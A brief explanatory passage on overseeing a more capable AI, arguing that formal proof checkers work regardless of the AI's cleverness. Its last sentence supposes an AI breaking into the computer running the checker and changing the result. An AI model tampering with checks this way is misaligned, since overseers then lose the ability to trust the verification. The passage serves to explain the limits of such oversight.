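Some forms of oversight can work on a more capable AI, but only if it stays within the rules. A program that checks mathematical proofs correctly will reject a false proof however clever the AI is, so overseers who accept only work checked this way do not need to match the AI's strategic skill. The checker offers no protection against an AI that can break into the computer running it and change the result.
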